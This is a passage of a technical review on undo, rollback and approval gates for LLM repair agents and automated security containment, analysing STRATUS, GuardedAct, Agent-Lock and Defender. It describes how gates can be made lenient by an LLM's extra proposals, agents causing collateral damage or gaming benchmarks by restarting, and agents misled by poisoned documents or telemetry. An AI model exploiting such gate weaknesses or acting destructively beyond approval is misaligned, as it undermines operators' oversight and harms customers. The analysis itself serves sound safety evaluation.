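A prototype built for Amazon's cloud records the state of an organisation's resources at a checkpoint. If the administrator later asks for a rollback, a planning program searches for a sequence of available commands that would restore the recorded state, with alternatives in case a command fails. Executing a ten-step plan took about 145 seconds. Some commands, such as deleting a disk, cannot be reversed, so the prototype delays their effect. It marks the disk as deleted but removes it only when the administrator confirms the whole set of changes. Fortanix's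 *Key Undo Policy* describes a similar delay for encryption keys, in which customers can set a period during which a key's destruction can be reversed.

The prototype can also check, before a change is made, whether it can be undone. The administrator first lists the properties that an undo must restore. Someone who changes the number of web servers, for example, may not care about each server's creation time. For every command and every relevant starting state, the checker works out the possible results and uses the planner to look for a way back from each. If any result has none, the command is not undoable. Checking 35 commands required solving 1,330 planning problems and took 11 seconds. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that one can always reach a state at least as good as the original.

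The checker considers only the properties the administrator lists. If the list omits the network address, and a partner company accepts connections only from the old address, the checker will approve an undo that cuts the partner off. Weber and colleagues also left the machines' internal state to future work, so their undo can rebuild an arrangement of machines but can't restore what was in memory.

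### Transactional No-Regression

An LLM agent may try a repair that nobody has checked in advance, so the undo has to cover whatever it tries. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of LLM agents that repair cloud services without human help. Separate agents detect failures, diagnose them, carry out repairs and undo repairs that fail. The design is meant to guarantee that the agents do not leave a service worse than they found it, a property called Transactional No-Regression.

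"Worse" needs a definition. They measure the severity of a system state *s* as:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| the number of service-level agreement violations, and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system. Agents that only read information never change it.
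- Undo is faithful. If a repair takes the system from the state *s*(pre) to *s*(post), undoing it restores *s*(pre) exactly.
- Each repair attempt, called a transaction, contains at most *K* commands. In STRATUS, *K* is 20.

Before a transaction, the repair agent records the current state. It runs its commands in order and then measures the severity again. If the system has not crashed and the severity has not increased (μ(*s*(post)) ≤ μ(*s*(pre))), the transaction commits and its changes stay. Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores the recorded state.

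Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two repairs. In one, the agent closes a machine to new work, moves its programs elsewhere and starts more copies of them. Severity rises from 12 to 18, then falls to 9. The transaction commits despite the temporary rise because 9 is lower than the initial 12. In the other, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the transaction aborts and severity returns to 15.

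Let *b* be the severity when the agents first detect the failure. The guarantee is that no visible state, meaning one outside a running transaction, is ever worse than *b*. The proof uses induction, showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

The claim holds at the start, when severity is *b*. Now suppose that some visible state has a severity of at most *b*. The next visible state can arise in three ways. If an agent only reads information, the state does not change. If a transaction commits, the commit rule ensures that severity does not rise, so it is still at most *b*. If a transaction aborts, faithful undo restores the old state, whose severity was at most *b*. By induction, every visible state has a severity of at most *b*.

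The argument also shows that severity never rises from one visible state to the next, but severity need not fall, since an agent could abort every attempt and stay at 15 indefinitely. The practical benefit is that the agent can retry from a clean state, which greatly raised the success rate in one of Chen and colleagues' two benchmarks and made no difference in the other.

### What the guarantee leaves out

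A transaction can harm customers even when other agents see no change in severity. In the example of the faulty version, other agents see severity stay at 15, but customers experience 24 and then 30. STRATUS can retry up to nine times, so if all ten attempts went the same way, customers would suffer ten episodes at up to twice the original severity while other agents still saw 15.

The limit on length restricts this only loosely, because it counts commands, not minutes, and one command can take down a busy service. Chen and colleagues chose 20 after finding that their agents' success rate levelled off at about 15 steps, so they based the limit on what the agents need, not on how much disruption customers can tolerate. Bindschaedler's design also has transactions, but he states that each action takes effect immediately and is visible to the surrounding systems.

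The guarantee also covers only harm that the severity measure counts. Deleting records that nobody will need until the end of the month raises no alert today. Switching off a monitoring program might even lower the severity, because it stops sending alerts. Chen and colleagues warn that without their guarantee, side effects that trigger no alert could go unnoticed and build up over time, but the guarantee does not undo them if the transaction commits.

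Adding everything into one score can hide harm that the score includes. Suppose an alert has a weight of 1 and a broken service promise a weight of 3. A system with 12 alerts and one broken promise scores 15. If a repair clears nine alerts but breaks two more promises, the score falls to 3 + 9 = 12 and the repair commits, even though the number of broken promises has tripled.

The proof depends on exact undo, which STRATUS can only approximate. Every action must have a corresponding undo, and the system keeps a stack of its actions so that it can reverse them in the right order. It blocks some destructive commands and converts others, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, especially for the internal state of applications and for interactions with outside systems. If a repair restarts a program,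 the undo can restore the program's settings but not its memory. If a repair causes the shop to email 5,000 customers, the undo can't unsend the emails. An undo must also work after a complete crash, when the tools that perform it may be down.

*POLAR* (2026) objects that STRATUS returns only a commit or abort verdict and builds its rollback from recorded actions, so nobody can inspect the rollback until the actions have run. If an action's undo is faulty, the action has already happened by the time anyone can find out.

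STRATUS assumes a single writer. This stops two of its agents from interfering with each other, but engineers, customers and other automation also change a live system, and a fault can get worse by itself. If a program is slowly running out of memory, severity may rise while an agent is only reading logs, which the proof rules out. Because of such outside changes, the commit rule might commit a harmful repair when traffic happens to fall at the same time, or abort a useful one when traffic rises. Letting several agents make changes at once would remove the restriction on writers but complicate the undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, since reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

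The proof is still correct. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that any proof about software leaves two gaps: the stated requirements may not match what people want, and the model may not match the real environment. Here, the severity measure is the requirement, and faithful undo and the single writer are part of the model. An operator who wants to rely on the guarantee has to check both the requirement and the model for the system at hand.

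### Twelve actions and their undo

The following table applies the distinction between state and effects to common containment and repair actions. The third column lists what remains lost even if the undo works perfectly.

| Action | How to undo it | What is lost anyway | What the undo depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Reconnect it | The hours of work or service missed | A management connection that still works during isolation |
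| Disable an account | Enable it again | Missed work and failed scheduled jobs | An administrator account that still works |
| Revoke sessions | No exact undo; users sign in again | Unsaved work | A working login service |
| Reset a password | Issue another password | Working time; programs that stored the old password fail until someone updates them | A safe way to identify the user and deliver the password |
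| Quarantine a file | Return it to its original place | Whatever failed without it | An intact copy, and a record of its location and permissions |
| Block an address | Remove the block | Orders and messages that nobody sends again | Knowing which rule caused the block |
| Shift traffic | Send it back | Requests that failed during the move | The original servers being healthy |
| Restart a program or machine | None | Contents of memory, including unsaved work and evidence of an attack | Recovery relies on what the program had saved to disk |
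| Roll back a software update | Install the update again | Repairs and features missing in the meantime | Both versions being able to read the current data |
| Terminate a cloud machine | Create a replacement | Memory, the machine's identity and any data stored only on it | A current template and backups |
| Wipe and rebuild a computer | Restore from a backup | Everything since the last backup, and evidence | A backup that is recent, complete and free of malware |
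| Destroy an encryption key | None, unless a waiting period applies | All data that only this key can decrypt | Someone noticing before the waiting period ends |

A restart is the action whose harm is easiest to underestimate, because it is routine and often fixes a fault within a minute. The evidence it destroys may be the only trace of how an intruder got in. It can also affect other services. In the Alibaba records that Bindschaedler analysed, restarting one service affected a median of 8 services and a maximum of 177.

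The last column matters most when many things fail together. A help desk can normally issue a new password in minutes, but not if the same faulty rule has locked the help desk's own accounts. Wiping a machine needs the most preparation. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) puts the downtime for a rebuilt machine at several minutes, but recovering its data can take far longer and may be impossible without a backup.

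### When the cause is still there

An undo may not last if the software retains the conclusion that led it to act. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes from a brief network fault that a database has crashed, and shuts it down. If staff restore the database without correcting that conclusion, the agent will shut it down again. In simpler software, a detection rule that wrongly flagged a file will likewise flag it again once it leaves quarantine, so staff usually have to add an exception to the rule as well.

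If the alert was right, undoing containment restores the attacker's access along with everyone else's, because containment doesn't remove the cause of the attack. Reconnecting an infected laptop lets the malware resume spreading, and re-enabling a stolen account lets the thief use it again. Adding an exception to the detection rule also prevents the rule from catching the malware again. Containment that expires automatically carries the same risk if the attacker is still there when it ends.

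Rolling back to a checkpoint does not by itself secure a compromised system. A checkpoint taken after the intrusion contains the attacker's foothold, and one taken before it still contains the weakness that let the attacker in. El Hamraoui and colleagues describe a similar problem for LLM agents. If a document with malicious instructions led an agent astray, resetting the agent to an earlier point only exposes it to the same document again. Brown and Patterson's repair step, which comes between the rewind and the replay, lets the operator close the weakness and edit the recorded requests so that the replay doesn't repeat the attack.

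The rule behind Transactional No-Regression would be unsafe for containment decisions. Isolating an infected server that customers use makes the service worse, and may raise the severity from 12 to 18 without a later drop to 9. The rule would then undo the isolation and reconnect the attacker, because severity measures the health of the service and not the attacker's access. Chen and colleagues designed the rule for repairing faults, where the state before a failed repair is bad but familiar.

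Undoing containment is therefore a decision under uncertainty, like the original isolation. On the earlier figures, keeping a laptop isolated for another hour costs $200, while releasing an infected one could cost $160,000. An extra hour of checking is worthwhile if it prevents the release of an infected laptop at least once in 800 times. A company that wants to reverse mistaken isolations faster should first reduce the time it takes to notice the mistake and the time the laptop waits in a queue. It should be more reluctant to cut the time staff spend checking whether the alert was true.

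## Controlled experiments: repair agents with undo, simulation and approval gates

Researchers can test whether undo helps a repair agent by deliberately breaking an application and letting the agent try to restore it. Some have also tested gates that simulate an action before allowing it. These experiments matter because few exist. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 works in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems.

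### How the test beds work

A test bed runs an application on a group of computers, along with a program that imitates customers' requests. The researchers inject a fault, for example by changing the network port on which one service accepts requests, and requests start to fail. The agent can read logs and measurements and issue commands that change the system. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the service is working again.

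Chen and colleagues tested their STRATUS agents on two such test beds from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Both use applications made of many small services that call one another and run on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and monitors programs across a group of machines. Most of AIOpsLab's 86 problems require the agent only to notice, locate or explain a failure, and 13 require it to repair one.

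Two test beds from 2026 are harder. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes several of the researchers behind STRATUS, offers 90 problems with faults in hardware and operating systems as well as in applications. It also adds harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashes and recovers, to test whether they distract the agent. Some failures sustain themselves. In one problem, each request times out after 50 milliseconds and is retried up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the system overloaded after the shortage has ended.

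*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer problems but checks the repairs more thoroughly. Its 20 tasks run on two open-source business applications and a workplace chat system that the researchers built. After the agent stops, traffic continues for three minutes while software measures errors and delays. The checks also include restarting the affected service or triggering the fault again to see whether the repair lasts.

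| Test bed | Repair problems | What counts as a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 13 | Every service is running afterwards |
| ITBench | 18 in the STRATUS test | The alert has cleared |
| SREGym | 90 | The injected fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | Service is normal under continued traffic, the repair lasts, protected data is intact, and the agent changed only what it was allowed to |

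According to Fu and colleagues, the last of these four is the only one that checks for collateral damage or short-lived repairs. An agent that restores the service by deleting a queue of unprocessed orders might pass the other three.

### STRATUS with and without undo

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems (69.2%), while the best earlier agent solved 6 with the same model. On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), while ITBench's own agent succeeded 9.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues summarise these results as an improvement of at least 1.5 times, which also held for two weaker models.

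STRATUS's lead on AIOpsLab is only three problems. If the two agents were equally good and together solved 15 of their 26 attempts, STRATUS would lead by three or more about one time in five by chance. Its lead on ITBench is too large to attribute to chance, but in eight of the ITBench problems it succeeded by restarting the failing programs one by one. This worked because the fault injector could not identify restarted programs and so did not inject faults into them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or a defective disk.

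There is better evidence for the undo itself. Chen and colleagues ran STRATUS on the 13 AIOpsLab problems in two reduced versions:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries, but no undo between them | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| A single attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

A single attempt solved two problems, retrying without undo solved three, and retrying from a restored state solved nine. If undo made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between the two retry methods about one time in 40. Undo probably helps because a failed repair leaves a second fault behind, which the next attempt would otherwise have to deal with as well.

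These scores measure how often the agent succeeds, but not how much harm it does while trying. A repair that works on the first attempt scores the same as one that works after nine failures. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. It was also slower than the best earlier agent, which took 223 seconds on average.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *AOI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49 of the 86 AIOpsLab problems with the test bed's standard agent. That total includes easier tasks, such as noticing a failure, as well as repairs, so it can't be compared with 9 out of 13. Clark and colleagues retested STRATUS with two newer models, alongside the general coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Between 40.4% and 78.5% of repairs succeeded, depending on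 the agent and model. The agents did well on application faults but much worse on faults in other layers, and when two things were broken they tended to find only part of the problem.

On Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with models from five companies. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. A failure doesn't necessarily mean the agent did harm, because a trial also fails if the agent runs out of time or leaves the fault in place. But someone else would still have to finish the repair, and some systems may be in a worse state than before.

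In a rare comparison of people and automated systems, Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios in DBA-Bench, a database repair test, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

### Simulating an action before allowing it

STRATUS finds out whether a repair is harmful by carrying it out. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose predicting the harm first. Their system, GuardedAct, works in four steps:

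1. It takes in a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements.
2. An LLM proposes a ranked list of actions. It can choose only from restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests and rolling back a configuration.
3. A simulator tries each action on a simplified copy of the system. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements and follows the action's effects for 60 simulated seconds.
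4. A gate calculates how safely the action could be reversed. If the score is high enough, the software executes the action, and otherwise it asks a person.

Cai and colleagues injected five faults into a demonstration social network on a Kubernetes cluster: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unreliable network connection. They injected each fault 100 times, for 500 trials in total. A trial counted as a recovery if the system was healthy within five minutes. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

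| | LLM acts directly | Fixed rules | LLM limited to five actions | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions passed to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

The simplest safeguard, limiting the LLM to five kinds of action, accounted for 14 of the 23.4 percentage points by which recovery improved and 11.4 of the 20.4 points by which collateral damage fell. It needs no simulator, and the version that used it alone was the fastest.

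GuardedAct also had the advantage of being able to hand difficult cases to a person. If the version limited to five actions had handed a random 35% of its actions to a person, and those actions had done no damage, its collateral damage would have fallen from 14.2% to about 9.2%. GuardedAct's was 5.2%, so it seems to have chosen which actions to hand over better than chance would.

The recovery rate is harder to interpret, because Cai and colleagues do not say how they counted the cases passed to a person. If each trial involved one action, the software acted alone in 65% of trials. Even if all of those recovered, at least 22 percentage points of the 87.4% recovery rate would have to come from the other cases, which someone would have had to review and repair within five minutes. The average recovery time of 61 seconds leaves little time for that, so either the average excludes those cases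 or the experiment assumed almost instant approval, faster than an on-call engineer would give at night.

### Testing the gate's formula

The gate depends on two calculations. The first estimates the blast radius *B* of an action *a*:

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*|*a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target on the dependency map. The weight *w* is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the fraction of the simulated minute during which the action makes that service markedly slower or more prone to errors. The second calculation gives the rollback confidence:

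*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) × (1 − *r*(*a*))

Here *r* is a fixed score for how easily someone can undo that kind of action. Cai and colleagues set it from 30 hand-labelled past recoveries: 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. *B*max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the same incident. By default, the software executes an action if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6.

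The weakness is that the gate divides by *B*max, so it compares an action with the other proposals and not with any fixed standard of harm. The following cases use invented blast radii.

| Action | *B* | *B*max | *r* | *RC* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly harmless restart, the only proposal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Ask a person |
| A restart that disrupts several busy services, proposed beside something worse | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.64 | Execute |
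| The same disruptive restart, the only proposal | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Ask a person |
| A configuration rollback with the largest blast radius on the list | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Execute |

The software executes the disruptive restart but asks for approval of the nearly harmless one, although the disruptive restart has 120 times the blast radius. Any restart passes the gate if its blast radius is at most 44% of the largest on the list. An LLM that adds one proposal with a very large blast radius therefore makes the gate more lenient towards the rest. If the lone restart had a blast radius of zero, the formula would divide zero by zero.

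The gate also never stops a configuration rollback, because the rollback confidence for that action can't fall below 0.90, however many services the simulator predicts it will damage. Yet a configuration rollback can do lasting harm by removing a security repair or a setting that the current data requires.

Cai and colleagues label each action low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with a fixed standard, the blast radii of 50 past incidents. But the decision formula does not use the label, so an action labelled high risk can still run without approval. If the formula divided by a fixed blast radius taken from those incidents, one proposal could not change the decision on another.

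Two of the experiment's results also conflict. When Cai and colleagues removed the gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to risky actions causing further failures. But when they loosened the gate by lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.3, recovery rose from 65% to 94%, while the rate of harm rose from under 2% to 12%.

A gate with a threshold of 0.3 sends only about 5% of actions to a person, so it is already close to no gate. It is hard to see how letting those few actions through could lower recovery from 94% to roughly 70%. The version without a gate may have differed in some other way, such as lacking the rollback that follows a failed health check. Until someone explains the difference, the experiment is better evidence that the gate reduces harm, which is consistent with both results, than that it increases recovery.

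### The security counterparts

No comparable experiment has let an LLM agent contain attacks on a live company network and measured what the agent broke. The closest work reports measurements for one part and proposes a larger design that nobody has tested yet.

*SENTINEL-RL* proposes several safeguards for automated containment, but its experiments tested none of them. The design lets software take only reversible actions on its own, requires a reversal script for each action, and simulates containment on a copy of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working server that translates internet names into addresses. The experiments instead measured attack detection on recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include staged attacks. On eight days of records that the system had not seen in training, 91% of its attack verdicts were correct and it found 87%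 of the attacks.

The trained model can choose among four ways of gathering more evidence, such as querying the endpoint software, or end the investigation with a verdict, but it has no containment actions. Recorded data could not have tested containment, because it doesn't show what would have happened if a machine had been disconnected. A precision of 91% would exceed the 56% threshold for the earlier login server, but as Axelsson's example showed, precision depends on how common attacks are, and it may be much lower on another network.

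The system takes a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation with an explanation, and an LLM takes 60% of that time to write the explanation. The timing stops when the recommendation appears on the screen, so it excludes human approval, although the abstract describes the cycle as including it.

The approval rules are also inconsistent. One passage of *SENTINEL-RL* requires human approval for every infrastructure change, while another lets reversible containment run once a second LLM has checked the reasoning. The paper classifies disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although reconnecting it is simple. Under that classification, the reversible-only rule would prevent software from isolating the laptop with suspected ransomware.

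Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a paper for a workshop at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested a gate called Agent-Lock, which is software that sits between an LLM agent and the tools that carry out its actions. It checks each proposed action against records of which machines are critical, who has approved which changes, and how trustworthy the source of the evidence is. It always blocks disruptive actions against the most critical machines, such as those that manage logins.

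The test used 50 synthetic incidents, each run five times: 20 real threats, 15 harmless oddities and 15 cases meant to mislead the agent. Without Agent-Lock, the agent took a wrong or destructive action in 14% of the harmless cases and 22% of the misleading ones. Agent-Lock reduced both figures to zero, but correct responses to real threats fell from 98% to 94%. The check took 54 milliseconds on average.

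Zero failures in 30 cases is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish that the true rate is close to zero. If Agent-Lock failed on 9% of such incidents, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. One result also doesn't fit the others. When Addington switched off only the check on the source of evidence, 8 of 10 misleading cases succeeded. Those 8 are more than half of the 15 misleading cases, yet the agent with no protection failed on only 22%.

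Agent-Lock's guarantee for critical machines follows directly from its blocking rule, as long as the machines are labelled correctly. It treats unknown machines as critical as a precaution, but it doesn't protect a machine that has become critical since it was labelled. The rule can also block actions that are worth taking. On the earlier figures, isolating the login server is worthwhile if an attack is more than 56% likely, but Agent-Lock would block the isolation even at 99%.

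The part of the design most relevant to correlated false positives limits how many disruptive actions the agent can take in a given period. For example, more than three medium-risk actions within a minute would require a person's approval. In the scenario where one faulty rule isolates 10,000 computers, such a limit could stop the damage almost at once. But Addington measured only the checks on individual plans and left the limits on sequences of actions for later tests.

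*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) deals with planning a response rather than approving it. The researchers trained a fairly small LLM on 50,000 examples to judge how far a recovery has progressed. Progress is measured by six yes-or-no items: whether the attack has been contained, the attack assessed, the evidence preserved, the attacker removed, the system hardened and service restored. At each step, the LLM proposes three actions, simulates three possible continuations for each, and picks the action with the fastest predicted recovery.

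On logs from four collections of recorded attacks, the planner's plans were up to 23% faster than those of three larger models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Time was measured in actions rather than minutes. Each action counts as one unit, with a penalty of one more if another LLM, GPT-5.2, judged it unnecessary, and a penalty of 20 if the plan fails to complete the recovery. The planner also uses GPT-5.2 when its predictions fail, so the scoring may be biased towards plans that GPT-5.2 helped to shape.

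Speed would be a problem in a live attack. Producing a plan of five actions took 20 minutes on average, and CrowdStrike put the average time before an intruder moves to a second machine at 29 minutes. The method also cannot represent harm. In its simulations, each of the six items can change from "no" to "yes" but never back, so no action can let the attacker return or take down a working service. Disconnecting a healthy server might count as unnecessary and add one extra unit of penalty, whether the server held test files or a hospital's records.

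### When the diagnosis is wrong

All of these safeguards examine the action, but a harmless, reversible and permitted action can still be aimed at the wrong problem. Suppose a shop's checkout fails because its database is overloaded, but the agent wrongly identifies the service that calculates delivery charges as the cause and proposes rolling back its configuration. The simulator predicts no harm and the gate gives the action a high score, so the rollback proceeds. Checkout is still failing, and customers now also see last month's delivery charges. If no alert covers those charges, an undo rule like that of STRATUS will keep the change.

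Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can execute an action that looks safe in the simulator but targets the wrong service. They assumed that the diagnosis would identify the right service, but in tests by Clark and colleagues, the agents' diagnoses were right in only 38.1% to 72.6% of cases, depending on the agent and the model. A second simulation would not catch this error, because it would start from the same diagnosis.

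A repair doesn't always need a correct diagnosis. STRATUS explained the cause correctly in 34.6% of AIOpsLab's diagnosis problems, about half its success rate on repairs. For example, moving work off a faulty machine restores service whichever part has failed. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a good repair. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark, R2Act, in which agents chose an invalid action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. Testing diagnosis and repair separately, as AIOpsLab does, therefore can't show how often an agent will handle a whole incident successfully.

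An agent's information can also be wrong because someone has tampered with it. Manipulated telemetry has led operations agents to take harmful actions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also note this risk in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Researchers have tested structure-aware telemetry sanitisation as a defence.

An undo can leave a wrong input behind inside the agent. Servers that run LLMs often keep intermediate results from earlier text to save time. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which results kept from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer included the text of that attempt. Clearing the stored results solved the problem every time. An experiment that restores only the application between attempts may therefore not give the agent a clean start.

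### The limits of test beds

These test beds hardly measure false positives, the central danger in automatic containment. Something is always broken in their repair problems, so an agent that always intervenes is not penalized for it. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab is the only live test bed with any cases where changing nothing is correct, and it has them only for some tasks. On the security side, Agent-Lock is an exception because it includes 15 harmless anomalies, but these are synthetic records rather than activity on a running network.

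The experiments also cannot measure how often rare events happen, because they include too few different incidents. GuardedAct's 500 trials repeated each of five faults 100 times, so they show how consistently it handles those five but give little evidence of how it would handle others. Even 500 different incidents without a disaster would be compatible with a disaster rate of one in 170. The company in the earlier example, which isolates all 10,000 of its computers by mistake on one day in 1,000, would probably see nothing wrong in a year of daily tests.

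The customers in a test bed are programs that send requests at a set rate and carry on as before when the service recovers. Real customers reload the page, call the help desk or buy elsewhere. A test bed can measure the reversal time *T*, but the permanent loss *L* is always zero. This favours agents that make many quick attempts, because simulated customers send the same requests after ten short outages as after none.

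In a controlled experiment, researchers also know exactly which services depend on which, because they installed them all. GuardedAct calculates an action's blast radius by adding up the harm to services on its map. If a payroll program uses the login service once a month and nobody has recorded that dependency, the program adds nothing to the sum, and the simulator will rate restarting the login service on payday as safe. Cai and colleagues accept that their map may be incomplete where services change quickly. A test on a company's real network would have to include such gaps to show how much they matter.

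The simulator can mispredict a repair's effects even when the map is correct. GuardedAct's copy of the system uses simplified stand-ins that replay five minutes of recent traffic and forecast one minute ahead. A restart that clears a service's cache may look harmless when traffic is low but overload the database when traffic rises an hour later. Cai and colleagues chose the replay and forecast lengths by weighing accuracy against speed on past incidents. A longer forecast might catch such delayed effects but would take longer to run.

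## Deployed systems: what they do automatically and what their makers report

Commercial security products disconnect real employees' laptops and lock their accounts, so records from these products could provide the evidence on false positives that test beds lack. But much of the public information about them comes from the companies that sell them. Microsoft documents Defender's automatic attack disruption in enough detail to follow an action from the first signal to its release.

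### From signals to an action

Microsoft's attack disruption acts on a whole incident rather than a single alert, and its rules are built into the product, so customers don't have to write them.

Appel, a practitioner who writes about Microsoft's security products, staged an attack on a laboratory network to see how attack disruption responded. He began on a server that Defender did not protect and stole the password of "Bill", an administrator with control over the whole Windows network. As Bill, he created a second administrator account called "Backup", signed in remotely to a central server, and tried to run Impacket, a toolkit that attackers use to execute commands on other machines. Real administrators also create accounts and sign in to servers remotely, so those two steps alone would be weak evidence of an attack, but combined with the toolkit they were enough for Defender to act.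 It disabled Bill's account, ended the remote session, and blocked both Bill and Backup from every protected machine. Appel also tried to create a third account from the unprotected server, but this failed.

The test shows that the mechanism can stop one well-known kind of attack. It doesn't measure false positives, because it included no harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as hurried maintenance by real administrators. A company that uses only some of Defender's products may also get different results. Microsoft says that some detections need signals from a particular product, and that protection widens as a company deploys more products.

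### What each action does

Microsoft's overview and *Take response actions on a device* describe five main actions. "Protected" computers are those that run Defender for Endpoint, the part of the product that monitors individual machines.

| Action | How it works | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Protected computers refuse traffic to and from the suspect device | An operator releases it |
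| Contain an address | Protected computers refuse traffic to and from the address of a device that Defender does not manage | An operator undoes it |
| Contain a user | Protected computers end the account's remote sessions and refuse new ones | By itself within five days, or earlier if an operator undoes it |
| Disable a user | The company's account directory refuses the account | An operator enables it again |
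| Isolate a device | Software on the suspect computer cuts off most of its own traffic | By itself after a time limit, or earlier if an operator releases it |

The difference between containing and isolating a device matters most for laptops. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) gives the example of a compromised laptop on a coffee shop's network. Containment does little there because no protected computers are nearby to refuse the laptop's traffic, but isolation works anywhere. If the laptop is switched off, containment works better because other computers can start refusing its traffic before it comes back. Defender retries an isolation for up to three days, after which an administrator has to order it again.

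Containing a user is meant to leave ordinary work alone, and it expires automatically. Appel found a limit of 12 hours, while Microsoft now gives five days. If nobody notices a mistaken containment and the employee can't work at all, five eight-hour days at the earlier rate of $200 an hour cost $8,000, which raises the threshold for acting from about 1.5% to 5%. That threshold is still low, but a five-day limit does little for an employee who needs the account today.

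Releasing a contained user earlier may be difficult because it requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises companies to reserve for emergencies. If no one with that role is available, the employee has to wait. Containment can also affect more than the user. When Defender enforces it on a domain controller, a server that checks sign-ins and permissions for a Windows network, it changes a central policy, and the domain controllers then synchronise the change among themselves. Undoing the containment triggers another synchronisation.

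Attackers might also trigger these actions. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use the product to disable all user accounts.

### Servers that other systems need

A domain controller is a real version of the central login server in the earlier example, and both companies and attackers value it because it controls logins across the network. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of attacks directed by a person, and that in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main machine from which the ransomware spreads. Leaving a compromised one connected is therefore very dangerous, but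 disconnecting it disrupts logins.

Microsoft Defender contains a domain controller only partly. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) explains that Defender identifies the server's role and blocks the network functions that the attack is using, while leaving essential ones running. It closes particular ports, which are numbered channels for different kinds of traffic, and blocks traffic in one direction only. The feature also covers the servers that translate names into network addresses and those that assign addresses to computers.

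For full isolation of the login server, the threshold was about 56%. If partial containment prevents 70% of the $800,000 damage, and a mistake costs $50,000 instead of $1,000,000, the threshold falls to 50,500 / 610,000, or about 8%.

On these figures, full isolation would still be the better choice once an attack is more than about 80% likely, because it prevents all of the damage. But the figures count the harm from the company's standstill only when the alert is wrong, even though employees can't sign in to an isolated login server when the alert is right either. Counting that harm in both cases makes partial containment more attractive, even when the evidence of an attack is strong.

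Microsoft's documents describing partial containment give no measurements of how much damage it prevents or how often it interrupts legitimate work. Microsoft does report a benefit from taking account of which assets are critical. It says that in 40% of triggered incidents, Defender disrupted attacks on valuable assets several days earlier. In another 40%, it says, the extra context let Defender act on weak signals in incidents it would previously have missed. These percentages are hard to use without the number of incidents. Acting on weaker signals might also produce more mistakes, which these percentages do not measure.

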